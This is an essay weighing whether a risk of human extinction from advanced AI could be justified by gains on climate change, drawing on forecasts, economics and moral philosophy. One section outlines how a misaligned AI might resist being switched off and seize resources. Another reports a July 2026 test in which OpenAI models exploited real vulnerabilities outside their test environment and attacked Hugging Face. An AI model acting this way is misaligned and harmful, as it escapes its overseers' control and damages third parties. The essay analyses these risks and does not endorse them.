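# Whether a risk of human extinction from AI can be justified by gains on climate change and other global problems

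## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Advanced artificial intelligence might help end some of the world's worst problems, but it might also kill everyone. This raises the question of how large a chance of human extinction, if any, it is reasonable to accept in return for a large gain on climate change, disease or poverty. Answering it requires forecasting, economics and moral philosophy. Climate change is the main example below.

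### Schmidt's bet and Marcus's reply

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, made a much-quoted version of the climate argument at a summit on AI and energy on 26 September 2024. The host, a US think tank called the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), gives that date in its summary, *Memo to the President on AI & Energy* (2024). The press picked up the argument in October, for example in Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024).

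An interviewer asked Schmidt whether the world could supply AI with electricity and still meet its climate goals. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, he answered that the world would miss the goals in any case, because "we're not organized to do it". He said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". He had already listed ways to save power, such as better batteries and lower losses in power lines, and said that AI's needs would far exceed the savings. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* adds that he expected AI to help develop more efficient energy sources.

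That answer contains two arguments. The first, that extra emissions hardly matter if the world is going to miss its targets anyway, is weak, because missing a target by a lot does more harm than missing it by a little. The second, that slowing AI down would also slow down the remedy, is a real bet and deserves a serious response.

Gary Marcus objected to Schmidt's position in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*. He pointed out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies and that the benefits Schmidt was counting on were still promises. The case that AI will harm the environment was much better supported, he argued, because companies were improving their systems mainly by making them bigger, and bigger systems use more power. He also accused Schmidt of conflating different kinds of AI. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, take most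 of the money and power, while the specialised systems that might help with climate take little of either. Marcus was writing before GPT-5 came out, and his jibe that these models could not reason reliably about river-crossing puzzles is now dated. But he also wrote that "Society has to have a vote here" and that a few billionaires should not settle a bet like this for everybody, and that point still holds.

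### Two trades that people run together

The downside of Schmidt's bet is higher emissions. The investor Andrew Beebe makes a newer version of this bet in *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (Heatmap News, 2026). He concedes that AI has financial costs, that data centres will use between 3% and 5% of the world's electricity by 2030, and that Google's emissions rose by more than 50% in the five years to 2024. SCSP is more hopeful still, and suggests that AI's demand for electricity could speed up the move to clean energy if governments plan for it. By contrast, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, expect fossil fuels to supply most of the extra demand, and fear that the AI race will bring a climate tipping point closer.

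These people disagree about a quantity. In principle, they could settle most of the disagreement by comparing the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted now with the tonnes avoided later. If the later reductions don't happen, the world will be hotter, but people will still be alive to try something else.

The trade changes when the possible harm is human extinction. Nobody can weigh deaths against tonnes of carbon without first deciding what each is worth, and after a loss nobody would be left to try again. Schmidt has spoken about this danger separately and in different terms. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reports that he said that once AI systems begin to improve themselves, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". Compact's *AI and the Myth of the Machine* recounts that in April 2025 he described the task as getting through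 "the eye of the needle" to AI's promised land without "killing everybody else". His climate remark is therefore not evidence that he would accept extinction risk for the sake of the climate, and it would be unfair to quote it as such.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, drew a similar line in October 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Says AI’s Benefits Are Worth ‘Bad Things Happening’* (2026) reports that he wants the world to accept some hacks, scams and misuse for the sake of AI's benefits, but not "the really catastrophic risks", such as a serious loss of control to AI. Rejecting a risk in an interview does not remove it, however. The Business Times' *‘Should accept some bad things happening’* covered the same interview alongside the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who said on leaving that AI's own developers think it "could kill us all" before the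 end of the decade. If that is even roughly what they believe, they are making the second trade by continuing to build AI, whether or not anyone defends it openly.

### The taxi and the bridge

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the second trade with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the impatient driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would obviously say no. Häggström then imagines Altman in the driver's position, deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5.

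Häggström names three differences between the cases and thinks that all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. First, the 1% risk in the taxi story is assumed, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from the AI. Second, the stakes are larger on both sides. Eight billion lives are at risk instead of four, and the possible gain is all the good that the product might do instead of five minutes saved. Third, the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives are at risk.

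I would be a stretch to grant him all of that.

An unknown probability could be tiny as easily as large, and Hattiangadi and colleagues hold that any rational estimate is "minuscule". The story is also convincing in large part because five minutes are worth so little. A passenger with 40 years left to live gives up, on average, 1% of them, or about 146 days, to save those five minutes (own arithmetic). If a man in the back seat were having a heart attack and the hospital were on the far bank, whether to jump would be a hard question. People who would accept some risk from AI think the world's sick and poor are in that man's position. The point about asking the other passengers still holds, since they would still want a say.

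Häggström also recalls a precedent for deciding under unknown odds. Before the first atomic test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and three of them looked into it. The test went ahead in July 1945. The three physicists' report, dated 1946, found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable".

### How AI could cause extinction at all

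The worry is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Häggström argues that it is possible, because evolution is unlikely to have made humans as clever as anything can be and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain. It may also come soon, especially if AI systems take over AI research. The danger is *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and controls more resources. A very capable misaligned system could therefore come into conflict with people who want to switch it off or who need the same resources. It would not need a robot body, since it could act over the internet and pay or persuade humans to do the rest.

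Hattiangadi and colleagues reject this at the second step. They argue that nobody can give a precise route to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in every area), so the expectation that it will arrive soon is speculation. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models exploited real vulnerabilities outside the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hattiangadi and colleagues also dispute the lesson that others drew from this. They blame OpenAI for training the models to persist, removing many safeguards and supervising them badly, and say the models had no intentions and did not "go rogue".

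They are right about who was responsible. But the argument for extinction risk requires only a capable system that persists towards something its makers did not want, whether or not it has intentions in the moral sense, and their own description of the incident fits such a system. Not knowing how AGI will be reached is a reason to be very uncertain about when it will be, and justifying "minuscule" would take a further argument.

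### The terms

*Extinction risk* is the probability that every human dies from a given cause. *Existential risk* is the probability of either extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but losing control to AI for ever. Existential risk from a given cause therefore cannot be lower than extinction risk from the same cause, so it matters which of the two a published estimate measures.

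*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Häggström supposes that releasing an AI model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. Eight billion times one in a million is 8,000, so the expected loss is 8,000 lives. If the model would save 10,000 lives when all goes well, releasing it saves about 2,000 more lives than it loses in expectation (own arithmetic). The 8,000 deaths are an average and not a possible outcome, because either the model saves 10,000 people or everyone dies.

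Gains and losses also occur at different times. A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which future benefits and harms count for less. At a rate r, a benefit or harm t years away keeps 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of its value, so a benefit 50 years away keeps about 23% of its value at 3% a year and about 61% at 1%. Some of the reasons economists give for discounting are fairly uncontroversial, such as that people in the future may be richer or that the benefit may never arrive. Counting a life for less only because it comes later is much more controversial. A high rate reduces the present value of preventing long-run harm from warming, but it also reduces the present value of the centuries of human life that extinction would eliminate.

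*Diminishing marginal utility* means that each further unit of income or life adds less well-being than the one before. Economists often assume that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, a person with $50,000 a year should be indifferent between keeping it and a coin toss that would leave her with either $100,000 or $25,000, even though the toss averages $62,500. People who are already comfortable therefore have a good deal to lose and less to gain from a gamble on enormous wealth. The same money adds far more well-being for someone in deep poverty, which is one reason the argument from reducing poverty is harder to dismiss than the argument from greater wealth in general.

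Another question is whose losses count. The *person-affecting view* is that only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count. The *impersonal view* is that the loss of future people who would otherwise have lived counts too. Häggström uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that, on conservative assumptions, 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet. With that number in place of eight billion, the expected loss from the one-in-a-million risk rises from 8,000 lives to 10 billion, mostly of people who would never be born.

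Häggström has some sympathy for this way of counting but calls it an "impractical detour", because the danger he describes threatens people alive today. He may be right if the aim is to persuade people, but it is hard to weigh the trade without choosing a view. The choice affects how much both the risk and the gains matter, because many of the people who would benefit from a stable climate are not born yet either, and which of them come to exist will depend partly on what people do now.

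### What the argument has to assume

To get from "AI could solve climate change" to "so the risk of extinction is worth taking", an advocate needs five premises.

1. **The gain is large.** Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes an essay of September 2024 in which Altman looked forward to "fixing the climate" along with founding a space colony. The premise needs a benefit of that order, with a fair chance of arriving, and not a few per cent off the electricity bill.

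2. **The gain depends on the risky system.** If specialised AI, or technology that already exists, could do the job, then the extra risk buys nothing. Friedman (2026), in *La superinteligencia no es la respuesta al cambio climático*, imagines a superintelligence in 2035, built for $15 trillion, whose advice is to decarbonise by investing over $6 trillion a year, a plan that humanity has had since the early 2020s. He thinks the world is short of will, not information. The premise also fails if people could get the same gain from a safer system by waiting for it.

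3. **The risk is small enough.** Estimates run from the "minuscule" of Hattiangadi and colleagues to the double-digit percentages of Häggström. The figure has to cover the whole course of development, because a 2% risk taken afresh with each new model leaves humanity with less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases (own arithmetic). Nor can an advocate choose this premise independently of the first. If the risk is tiny because AGI is not coming, then AGI will not fix the climate either.

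4. **Expected value is the right rule.** Häggström gives his 8,000 expected deaths serious weight, yet he declines to let the multiplication settle the matter, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle very small chances of very large losses.

5. **The decider is entitled to choose.** A gamble can be a good one and still not be yours to take with other people's lives. Schmidt and Altman speak for companies or for themselves, and the eight billion people in the back seat have not given either of them an answer.

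## How climate change differs from extinction

The most AI could do about climate change is prevent the harm that warming would otherwise cause. That harm is large, and much of it will fall on people who contributed little to the warming. But it is a different kind of harm from human extinction, and this difference limits how much extinction risk a stable climate could justify.

### How much harm to expect from warming

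The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its latest annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares countries' climate policies with their targets, on 21 October 2026. Under current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 and keep rising afterwards, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The figure is 2.6°C if governments keep their latest pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

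Schmidt was partly right that the world would miss its goals. UNEP now accepts that warming will pass 1.5°C by more than a trivial amount. The lowest path still open peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and has an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), that path would require emissions to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. It would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Even if the world misses its goals, it can still limit further warming. In the executive summary of its report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at today's rate add around 0.1°C to the peak. A remedy that arrived in 2040 would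 therefore be worth less than the same remedy in 2030, but it would still be worth a lot.

The most frequently quoted estimate of deaths from warming is 83 million by 2100, often given without the temperature rise it assumes. It comes from *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler 2021), which added deaths from heat and cold to a standard model of the climate and the economy. The estimate assumes 4.1°C of warming by the end of the century, well above what UNEP now expects. For 2.4°C, the model gives 9 million deaths. Annual deaths rise steeply with temperature, from about 100,000 below 2°C to over four million at 4°C. A straight line between the two totals would give about 26 million deaths at 2.8°C, but the model's answer is probably lower because its curve bends upwards (own arithmetic).

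Climate change could kill more people than that, because Bressler left out infectious disease and war, which are harder to quantify. He acknowledged that the estimate could "be a vast underestimate", according to SciTechDaily. It could also be too high. At the low end of his range, extra carbon saves lives on balance, presumably because milder winters kill fewer people. The World Health Organization included some of the missing causes in an older projection of about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat, or about five million over the two decades (own arithmetic). It assumed that economies would keep growing and health care would keep improving. Tens of millions of deaths over the century seems a fair guess under present policies, but it is too uncertain to carry much weight.

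Estimates of lost income are less reliable. The most prominent came from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, who put the damage at $38 trillion a year by 2049. They retracted the paper in December 2025. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that critics found anomalies in the data for a single country, Uzbekistan. The paper projected that warming would lower world output by 62% by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier estimates, but removing Uzbekistan brought the result into line with them. Another critic, Christof Schötz, showed that the paper understated its uncertainty. The three researchers corrected their work and now estimate a 17% loss of income after 26 years instead of 19%. Neither figure is safe to use, because Schötz thinks the correction leaves his problem unsolved, and the new version had not yet passed peer review when the researchers'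 institute, PIK, announced the retraction in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

The remaining estimates vary widely. DICE-2023, the latest version of the model that Bressler adapted, is at the low end. According to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), 3°C of warming reduces world output by 3.12% in this model. Of that, 1.62 percentage points come from a synthesis of the literature, 1 point is an adjustment for tipping points, and 0.5 points are a judgement about what the modellers missed. A rival formula in the same paper gives about 2.1%. Another lowers annual economic growth by roughly 0.6 percentage points at 3°C, which would leave output 26% lower after 50 years than it would otherwise be (own arithmetic).

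At the high end of damage estimates, Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, find that one degree of warming lowers world output by more than 20% in the long run, compared with 1–3% in conventional estimates. Economists usually compare each country's growth with its own temperature, but they used global temperature, which tracks extreme weather much more closely.

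Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) tested such claims against the past in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*. They took the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts for 2011–2019, which largely ignore the climate, added the damage that each formula implies, and checked whether the results were closer to actual growth. The best formulas removed up to about 6% of the forecasting error. The most severe ones implied that several economies would shrink when they did not. This is only weak evidence against the highest damage estimates, because the test covers a short period and modest warming. Damage estimates also generally exclude tipping points, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* points out, and the worst surprises would come from those.

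Suppose the pessimists are right, and warming halves what people would otherwise earn in 2100. If income per person would have grown by 2% a year for 75 years without that loss, it would have reached 4.4 times today's level, and half of that is still 2.2 times today's level (own arithmetic). Poor countries would do far worse than this average, and income doesn't measure deaths. Growth might also stop. But even the retracted estimate describes an economy with billions of people in it.

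### The two harms compared

Warming is slow enough for people to watch it happen and change course, and to some extent they have. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for around 4°C of warming, according to Dawn. Solar and wind power have since grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. But progress isn't steady. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept their pledges. A year later the figure is 2.6°C, because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards.

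Nobody knows how fast an AI catastrophe would happen. People might hand over control to AI gradually over years, which would leave time to stop, or the catastrophe might be over before most people had heard about it. There may well be warnings first, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably one. People can learn something from warnings, but they could not learn from extinction itself, whereas governments have learned much of what they know about climate policy from their own mistakes.

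Some losses from climate change would be irreversible, as human extinction would be. Even if people bring the temperature back down to 1.5°C, UNEP warns of irreversible changes to ice sheets, permafrost, ocean currents and coral. Warming of 1.5°C would destroy at least 70% of the world's coral reefs, and 2°C would destroy 99%. Species that die out in the meantime will not come back. A UN study of overshoot, reported by Health Policy Watch, concludes that on low-lying islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun", and a nation that loses its only land loses it permanently.

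The main difference between climate change and human extinction is that the irreversible losses from warming are partial. Each tenth of a degree of warming avoided saves some reef, ice and coastline, and people can keep protecting whatever remains. Human extinction would leave no people to protect. Someone who valued reefs but not people might consider climate change the worse harm, but even they should be wary of an AI that would use the planet's resources for something else.

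Warming is already killing people and will kill more, whereas AI might never cause extinction. This difference in certainty favours people who would take the AI risk, because it is reasonable to give more weight to a harm that is under way than to one that is only possible, as expected value does. But AI's help with climate change is also uncertain, so they would be risking extinction for a benefit that might not come. The size of the climate harm is uncertain too, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Total Economic Impact of Climate Change* (2022) found that bad surprises are more likely than good ones.

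The same meta-analysis found poorer countries much more vulnerable than richer ones, and the revised work of Kotz and his co-authors shows the heaviest losses in regions with low incomes and low past emissions. This gives the case for the AI bet much of its moral force. Rich countries have already gambled with poor people's lives by burning coal without asking them, and refusing a possible remedy because it is risky can look like one more decision at their expense. But while a farmer in Bangladesh would gain more than a banker in Zurich if the bet succeeded, she and her children would die along with him if it failed. For climate damage, she can at least claim compensation. Governments agreed in 2022 to set up a fund for countries that suffer such damage, and however little they contribute, there are people left to pay and to receive the money, as there would not be after extinction.

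### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked how much it matters that somebody survives. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The 99% war is clearly worse than peace, and the total war is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater.

He expected most people to see the step from peace to the 99% war as the greater loss, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, he wrote, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that billion years were a single day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take up less than half a second (own arithmetic). If the surviving 1% rebuilt, almost all of human history would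 still lie ahead, but a war that killed everyone would prevent it.

Parfit thought this argument would persuade more than just utilitarians, who add up happiness. It would also persuade people who care most about what humanity might achieve in science, art and moral understanding, because extinction would end all of that too.

The argument assumes that the survivors would recover and that the future would be good on the whole. If the last 80 million people would most likely dwindle and die out within a few generations, then the 99% war is nearly as bad as the total one, and the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war, contrary to Parfit. Someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness would not consider its loss a harm.

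In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion and found that he was right. Most of the people they asked thought extinction was very bad, but saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. More people agreed with Parfit that the second difference was bigger when they were told that survivors would have a long and very good future. This suggests that many people had not thought about the future, rather than that they had considered it and decided it doesn't count.

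Climate change is near the peaceful end of Parfit's scale. Even Bressler's 83 million deaths, spread over 80 years, are about 1% of the people alive now (own arithmetic). Accepting a risk of extinction to avoid those deaths means risking the death of everyone, and also the loss of humanity's future, which Parfit thought was worse still.

### If future people do not count

One objection is that nobody suffers from not being born. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in the 1970s that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it kills everyone now alive, but the billion years without people that follow are no loss to anyone. The difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is then just another 80 million deaths. That is close to Bressler's figure for deaths from warming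 this century in a 4.1°C world, so a person with this view could consider the difference, which Parfit thought enormous, about as bad as very severe warming.

But this doesn't justify the trade. Killing everyone alive would mean eight billion deaths, about 96 times Bressler's estimate of 83 million from climate change (own arithmetic). Extinction is far worse than climate change whether or not one accepts Parfit's argument, which affects only how much worse it is.

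An advocate who leaves future people out when counting the harm of extinction must also leave them out when counting the benefits of AI, and that removes a good part of the climate benefit. Climate policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so it changes who is born. A woman born in 2090 in a hot world would probably not exist if governments had cut emissions quickly, because her parents would have had different children or never met. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say on a strict person-affecting view that warming wronged her or that a remedy would have helped her. Parfit himself pressed this puzzle, known as the non-identity problem. Much of the harm also comes late. In Bressler's model, a million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 cause 5 deaths in 2046–2050 and 40 in 2096–2100. Some of those victims are children today, but many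 are not born yet.

Another reply stays within the person-affecting view. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people now alive depend on others living after them. If you learned that humanity would die out 30 days after your own peaceful death, much of what you do would start to seem pointless, whether you are looking for a cure for cancer or restoring a church. On his account, the end of humanity harms the living as well as the unborn. This is a good point, but it adds only one more harm to the living, and it cannot give the billion lost years anything like the weight that Parfit gave them.

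### Could climate change itself kill everyone?

The comparison so far has assumed that climate change would be terrible but survivable. If it could also cause human extinction, the comparison would change, because people would face some extinction risk whether or not they built the AI.

The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument for taking extreme warming seriously in a 2009 paper. His concern was how quickly the probability falls as the outcomes get worse, not whether disaster was likely. For human height, the probability falls so fast that nobody is four metres tall, and statisticians say such a distribution has a thin tail. Weitzman argued that the distribution for the climate has a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls more slowly, because people must infer from a short and noisy record both how strongly the planet responds to carbon and how wrong that inference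 might be. His rough guess was that a doubling of greenhouse gases, with feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, had about a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

Fat tails do strange things to expected value. Economists commonly suppose that the value of one extra dollar to somebody with income C is proportional to

C^(−η)

where η measures how quickly money loses its value as people get richer. Take η = 2. If a catastrophe cuts incomes to a tenth, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as before, and if it cuts them to a hundredth, 10,000 times as much. Now suppose that the first catastrophe has a 1% chance and the second 0.1%. The first contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected value of an extra dollar, and the second contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 (own arithmetic). The rarer disaster counts for more. If the pattern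 continues, each still rarer and still worse disaster adds more again, and the sum has no limit. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that people today should give up almost everything to pass on a little to the survivors of the worst case.

He did not take the infinity literally, and there is good reason not to, since it disappears once you put a finite value, however large, on avoiding the end of civilisation. But the answer then depends heavily on that value, which data cannot determine. William Nordhaus, who created DICE, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, chiefly that the value of a dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. He also thought it proved too much, since similar reasoning would require us to spend everything on deflecting asteroids.

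Warming of 10°C now looks much less plausible than it did in 2009, though nobody has ruled it out. In 2021 the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, narrowed its estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, judging it very likely to be between 2°C and 5°C. Climate policies have also improved.

Weitzman's argument does not support accepting a risk of extinction from AI for the sake of the climate. He listed "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers that might have similar tails. Anyone who lets the tail dominate the analysis of climate change must also let it dominate the analysis of AI, where the record is shorter and the uncertainty wider.

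Luke Kemp and ten co-authors returned to the extreme cases in a 2022 paper, *Climate Endgame*. They argued that researchers had neglected warming of 3°C and above, and asked whether it could lead to worldwide collapse or even extinction. Under one scenario they cited, with high emissions and fast population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with around 30 million today. They expected the worst damage to come from famine, extreme weather, war and disease, each making the others worse, rather than from heat alone. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie answered that climate research already relies too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Both criticisms can be right, since scientists can run an extreme scenario hundreds of times without asking whether governments would survive it.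 But *Climate Endgame* calls for research and gives no probability of extinction, so it can't show that the danger from climate is comparable to the danger from AI.

People usually cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 in *The Precipice* (2020). He meant this only as a rough order of magnitude, and it covers a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Ord found no convincing way for heat to kill everyone. Even with 20°C of warming, he thought, people could live and grow food on some coasts and highlands. John Halstead examined the evidence at much greater length in 2022 and struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000. These are careful judgements, not measurements, but I know of no serious estimate that makes climate change a likely cause of extinction.

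If we nonetheless accept Ord's figure, an AI that eliminated all existential risk from climate change would lower the total by 0.1 percentage points. If that were its only benefit, it would be worth building only if its own existential risk were below 1 in 1,000 (own arithmetic). This comparison doesn't require converting between lives and tonnes of carbon, because both risks involve the same kind of loss.

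The calculation leaves out the indirect routes to extinction, which worried Kemp and his co-authors more than heat did. Droughts and crop failures could push nuclear powers into a war, or spread new diseases by bringing people and animals into closer contact. A hotter planet would also make it harder to recover from a disaster with some other cause, which matters greatly on Parfit's view because he assumed the surviving 1% could rebuild. Ord calls something that makes other catastrophes more likely a risk factor. If warming raises the chance of nuclear war, then some of the risk usually attributed to nuclear war is due to climate change, and 1 in 1,000 is too low an estimate of climate change's total contribution. Nobody has a good estimate of how much too low it is. An AI that stabilised the climate would deserve credit for reducing this indirect risk as well.

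## What advanced AI could do for climate and other global problems

An AI that stabilised the climate would be very valuable, but the published estimates cover only the emissions that AI roughly like today's could prevent by 2035. Even the highest estimates would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### How much AI could cut emissions

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. This unit counts methane and other gases according to how much they warm the planet. The estimate covers electricity, meat and dairy, and cars and other light vehicles, which together cause about half of the world's emissions. The lead author, the economist Nicholas Stern, wrote the British government's 2006 review of the costs of climate change.

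The method relies on the S-shaped curve that sales of a successful new product tend to follow, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Stern and colleagues gave each low-carbon product one of five grades for how affordable it is, how attractive it is and how easy it is to get. They used the history of similar technologies to match each of the 125 possible combinations of grades to a market share. They then judged how far AI would improve the grades by 2035 and estimated the resulting extra sales. For electricity and cars, they also estimated how much more the same equipment could do with AI.

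Electricity accounts for 1.8 billion tonnes of the saving. AI would forecast supply and demand more accurately and coordinate batteries and electric cars, so that solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more power from the same capacity. That gain is ambitious, since the weather determines most of a solar farm's output. Cars contribute 0.5–0.6 billion tonnes, mainly through shared rides. The remaining 0.9–3.0 billion tonnes come from AI helping to develop better substitutes for meat and dairy, and the top figure requires substitutes to take up to half the market. At the upper end of the estimate, more than half the total saving depends on what people choose to eat (own arithmetic).

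The estimate could be too low because it leaves out half the economy and any future improvement in AI. It could also be too high because it ignores both rebound effects, the extra consumption that follows when something becomes cheaper or easier, and AI's help to polluting industries, such as finding more oil for oil companies. The data are not public, so outsiders can't easily check the grades that the estimate relies on heavily.

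The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reached a lower figure in 2025. Its *AI and climate change* estimates that wide adoption of existing uses, such as software that cuts the energy for heating and cooling a building by about 10%, would reduce carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, not counting any breakthroughs. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that this is about 5% of energy-related emissions and "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change". Stern and colleagues' estimate includes food, which explains part of the gap between the two. Without food, their figure falls to 2.3–2.4 billion tonnes, still well above the IEA's (own arithmetic).

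If the savings that Stern and colleagues estimate continued at the same level from 2035 to 2100, they would total between 208 and 351 billion tonnes, or roughly four to six years of the world's current emissions. Every five years of emissions add about 0.1°C, so AI would avoid about 0.1°C of warming by the end of the century, or a few hundredths of a degree on the IEA's figure (own arithmetic). These estimates are rough, since the savings might well grow after 2035. Avoiding a tenth of a degree is worthwhile, but it is a small part of the 2.8°C of warming that UNEP expects under current policies.

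Even these savings may not arrive. The IEA's estimate assumes wide adoption, but the agency saw "no momentum" towards this and thought the effect in 2035 could be marginal without it. Energy companies surveyed for the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Systemiq, the consultancy whose staff co-wrote the Stern study, warned that companies may gain less from using AI to address climate change than from using it to influence what people buy.

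Critics also doubt the evidence behind the wider claims. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a report for a group of environmental campaigns, collected 154 claims that some use of AI reduces emissions, taken from eight publications by Google, Microsoft, the IEA and others. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Google had for years repeated the claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. Joshi traced it to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. Google also compared the 1,000 tonnes emitted by running a tool that maps rooftops for solar panels with the six million tonnes that the panels avoided, although people might have installed many of those panels anyway.

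Joshi counted claims without considering how many tonnes of emissions each one involved, and a claim without a citation may still be true. He also didn't test the models that produced the two headline estimates. He describes the Stern result as a 36% cut in global emissions, but it is a 36% reduction in the gap between the expected emissions path and an ambitious one in three sectors. His count does show how little anyone has measured. Most of the large numbers are projections, and many of the examples supporting them come from the companies selling the product.

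### What AI adds to emissions

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the IEA projected in November 2026 that they would use 1,000 TWh in 2030, slightly more than the 950 TWh it had projected in April. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the growth from 2025 to 2030. Much of the extra power will come from fossil fuels. By 2030, gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal about half of it in China, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. The same article reports that data-centre emissions will rise 70% by then.

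These emissions are still smaller than the possible savings. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, a quarter of the 1.4 billion tonnes that existing AI uses could save. Stern and colleagues put the emissions at up to 1.6 billion tonnes, half of their lowest estimate of the savings. But companies are already building the data centres that will produce these emissions, while the savings depend on millions of firms and households changing what they do.

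The economic growth that AI brings may affect energy demand more than data centres do. The IEA estimates that this growth could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%, and that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption if companies overcome the barriers to using them. On those figures, the two effects could roughly cancel out. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia similarly think that the fear that AI will wreck the climate and the hope that it will solve the emissions problem alone are both exaggerated.

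### What holds climate action back

Much of the difficulty is political, as Friedman argued. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that governments at the COP31 climate talks in Antalya in November 2026 failed to adopt a goal for electricity to supply 35% of final energy by 2035. Down To Earth's *COP31* reports that India did not endorse the pledge and stressed fairness and financial support. Research can inform the argument about who should pay but can't settle it. Researchers have already used machine learning to compare about 1,500 climate policies and identify the ones that cut emissions most, but a government can still lose an election for adopting one of them.

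Money is another obstacle. Investment in electrification would have to average about $800 billion a year by 2035, nearly three times the recent level. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023. Stern and colleagues hope that AI will help lenders judge risk more accurately by pooling data on past projects. This should lower interest rates where lenders overestimate the risk. Rates would stay high where the risk is real, because the currency may collapse or the electricity company may not pay its bills.

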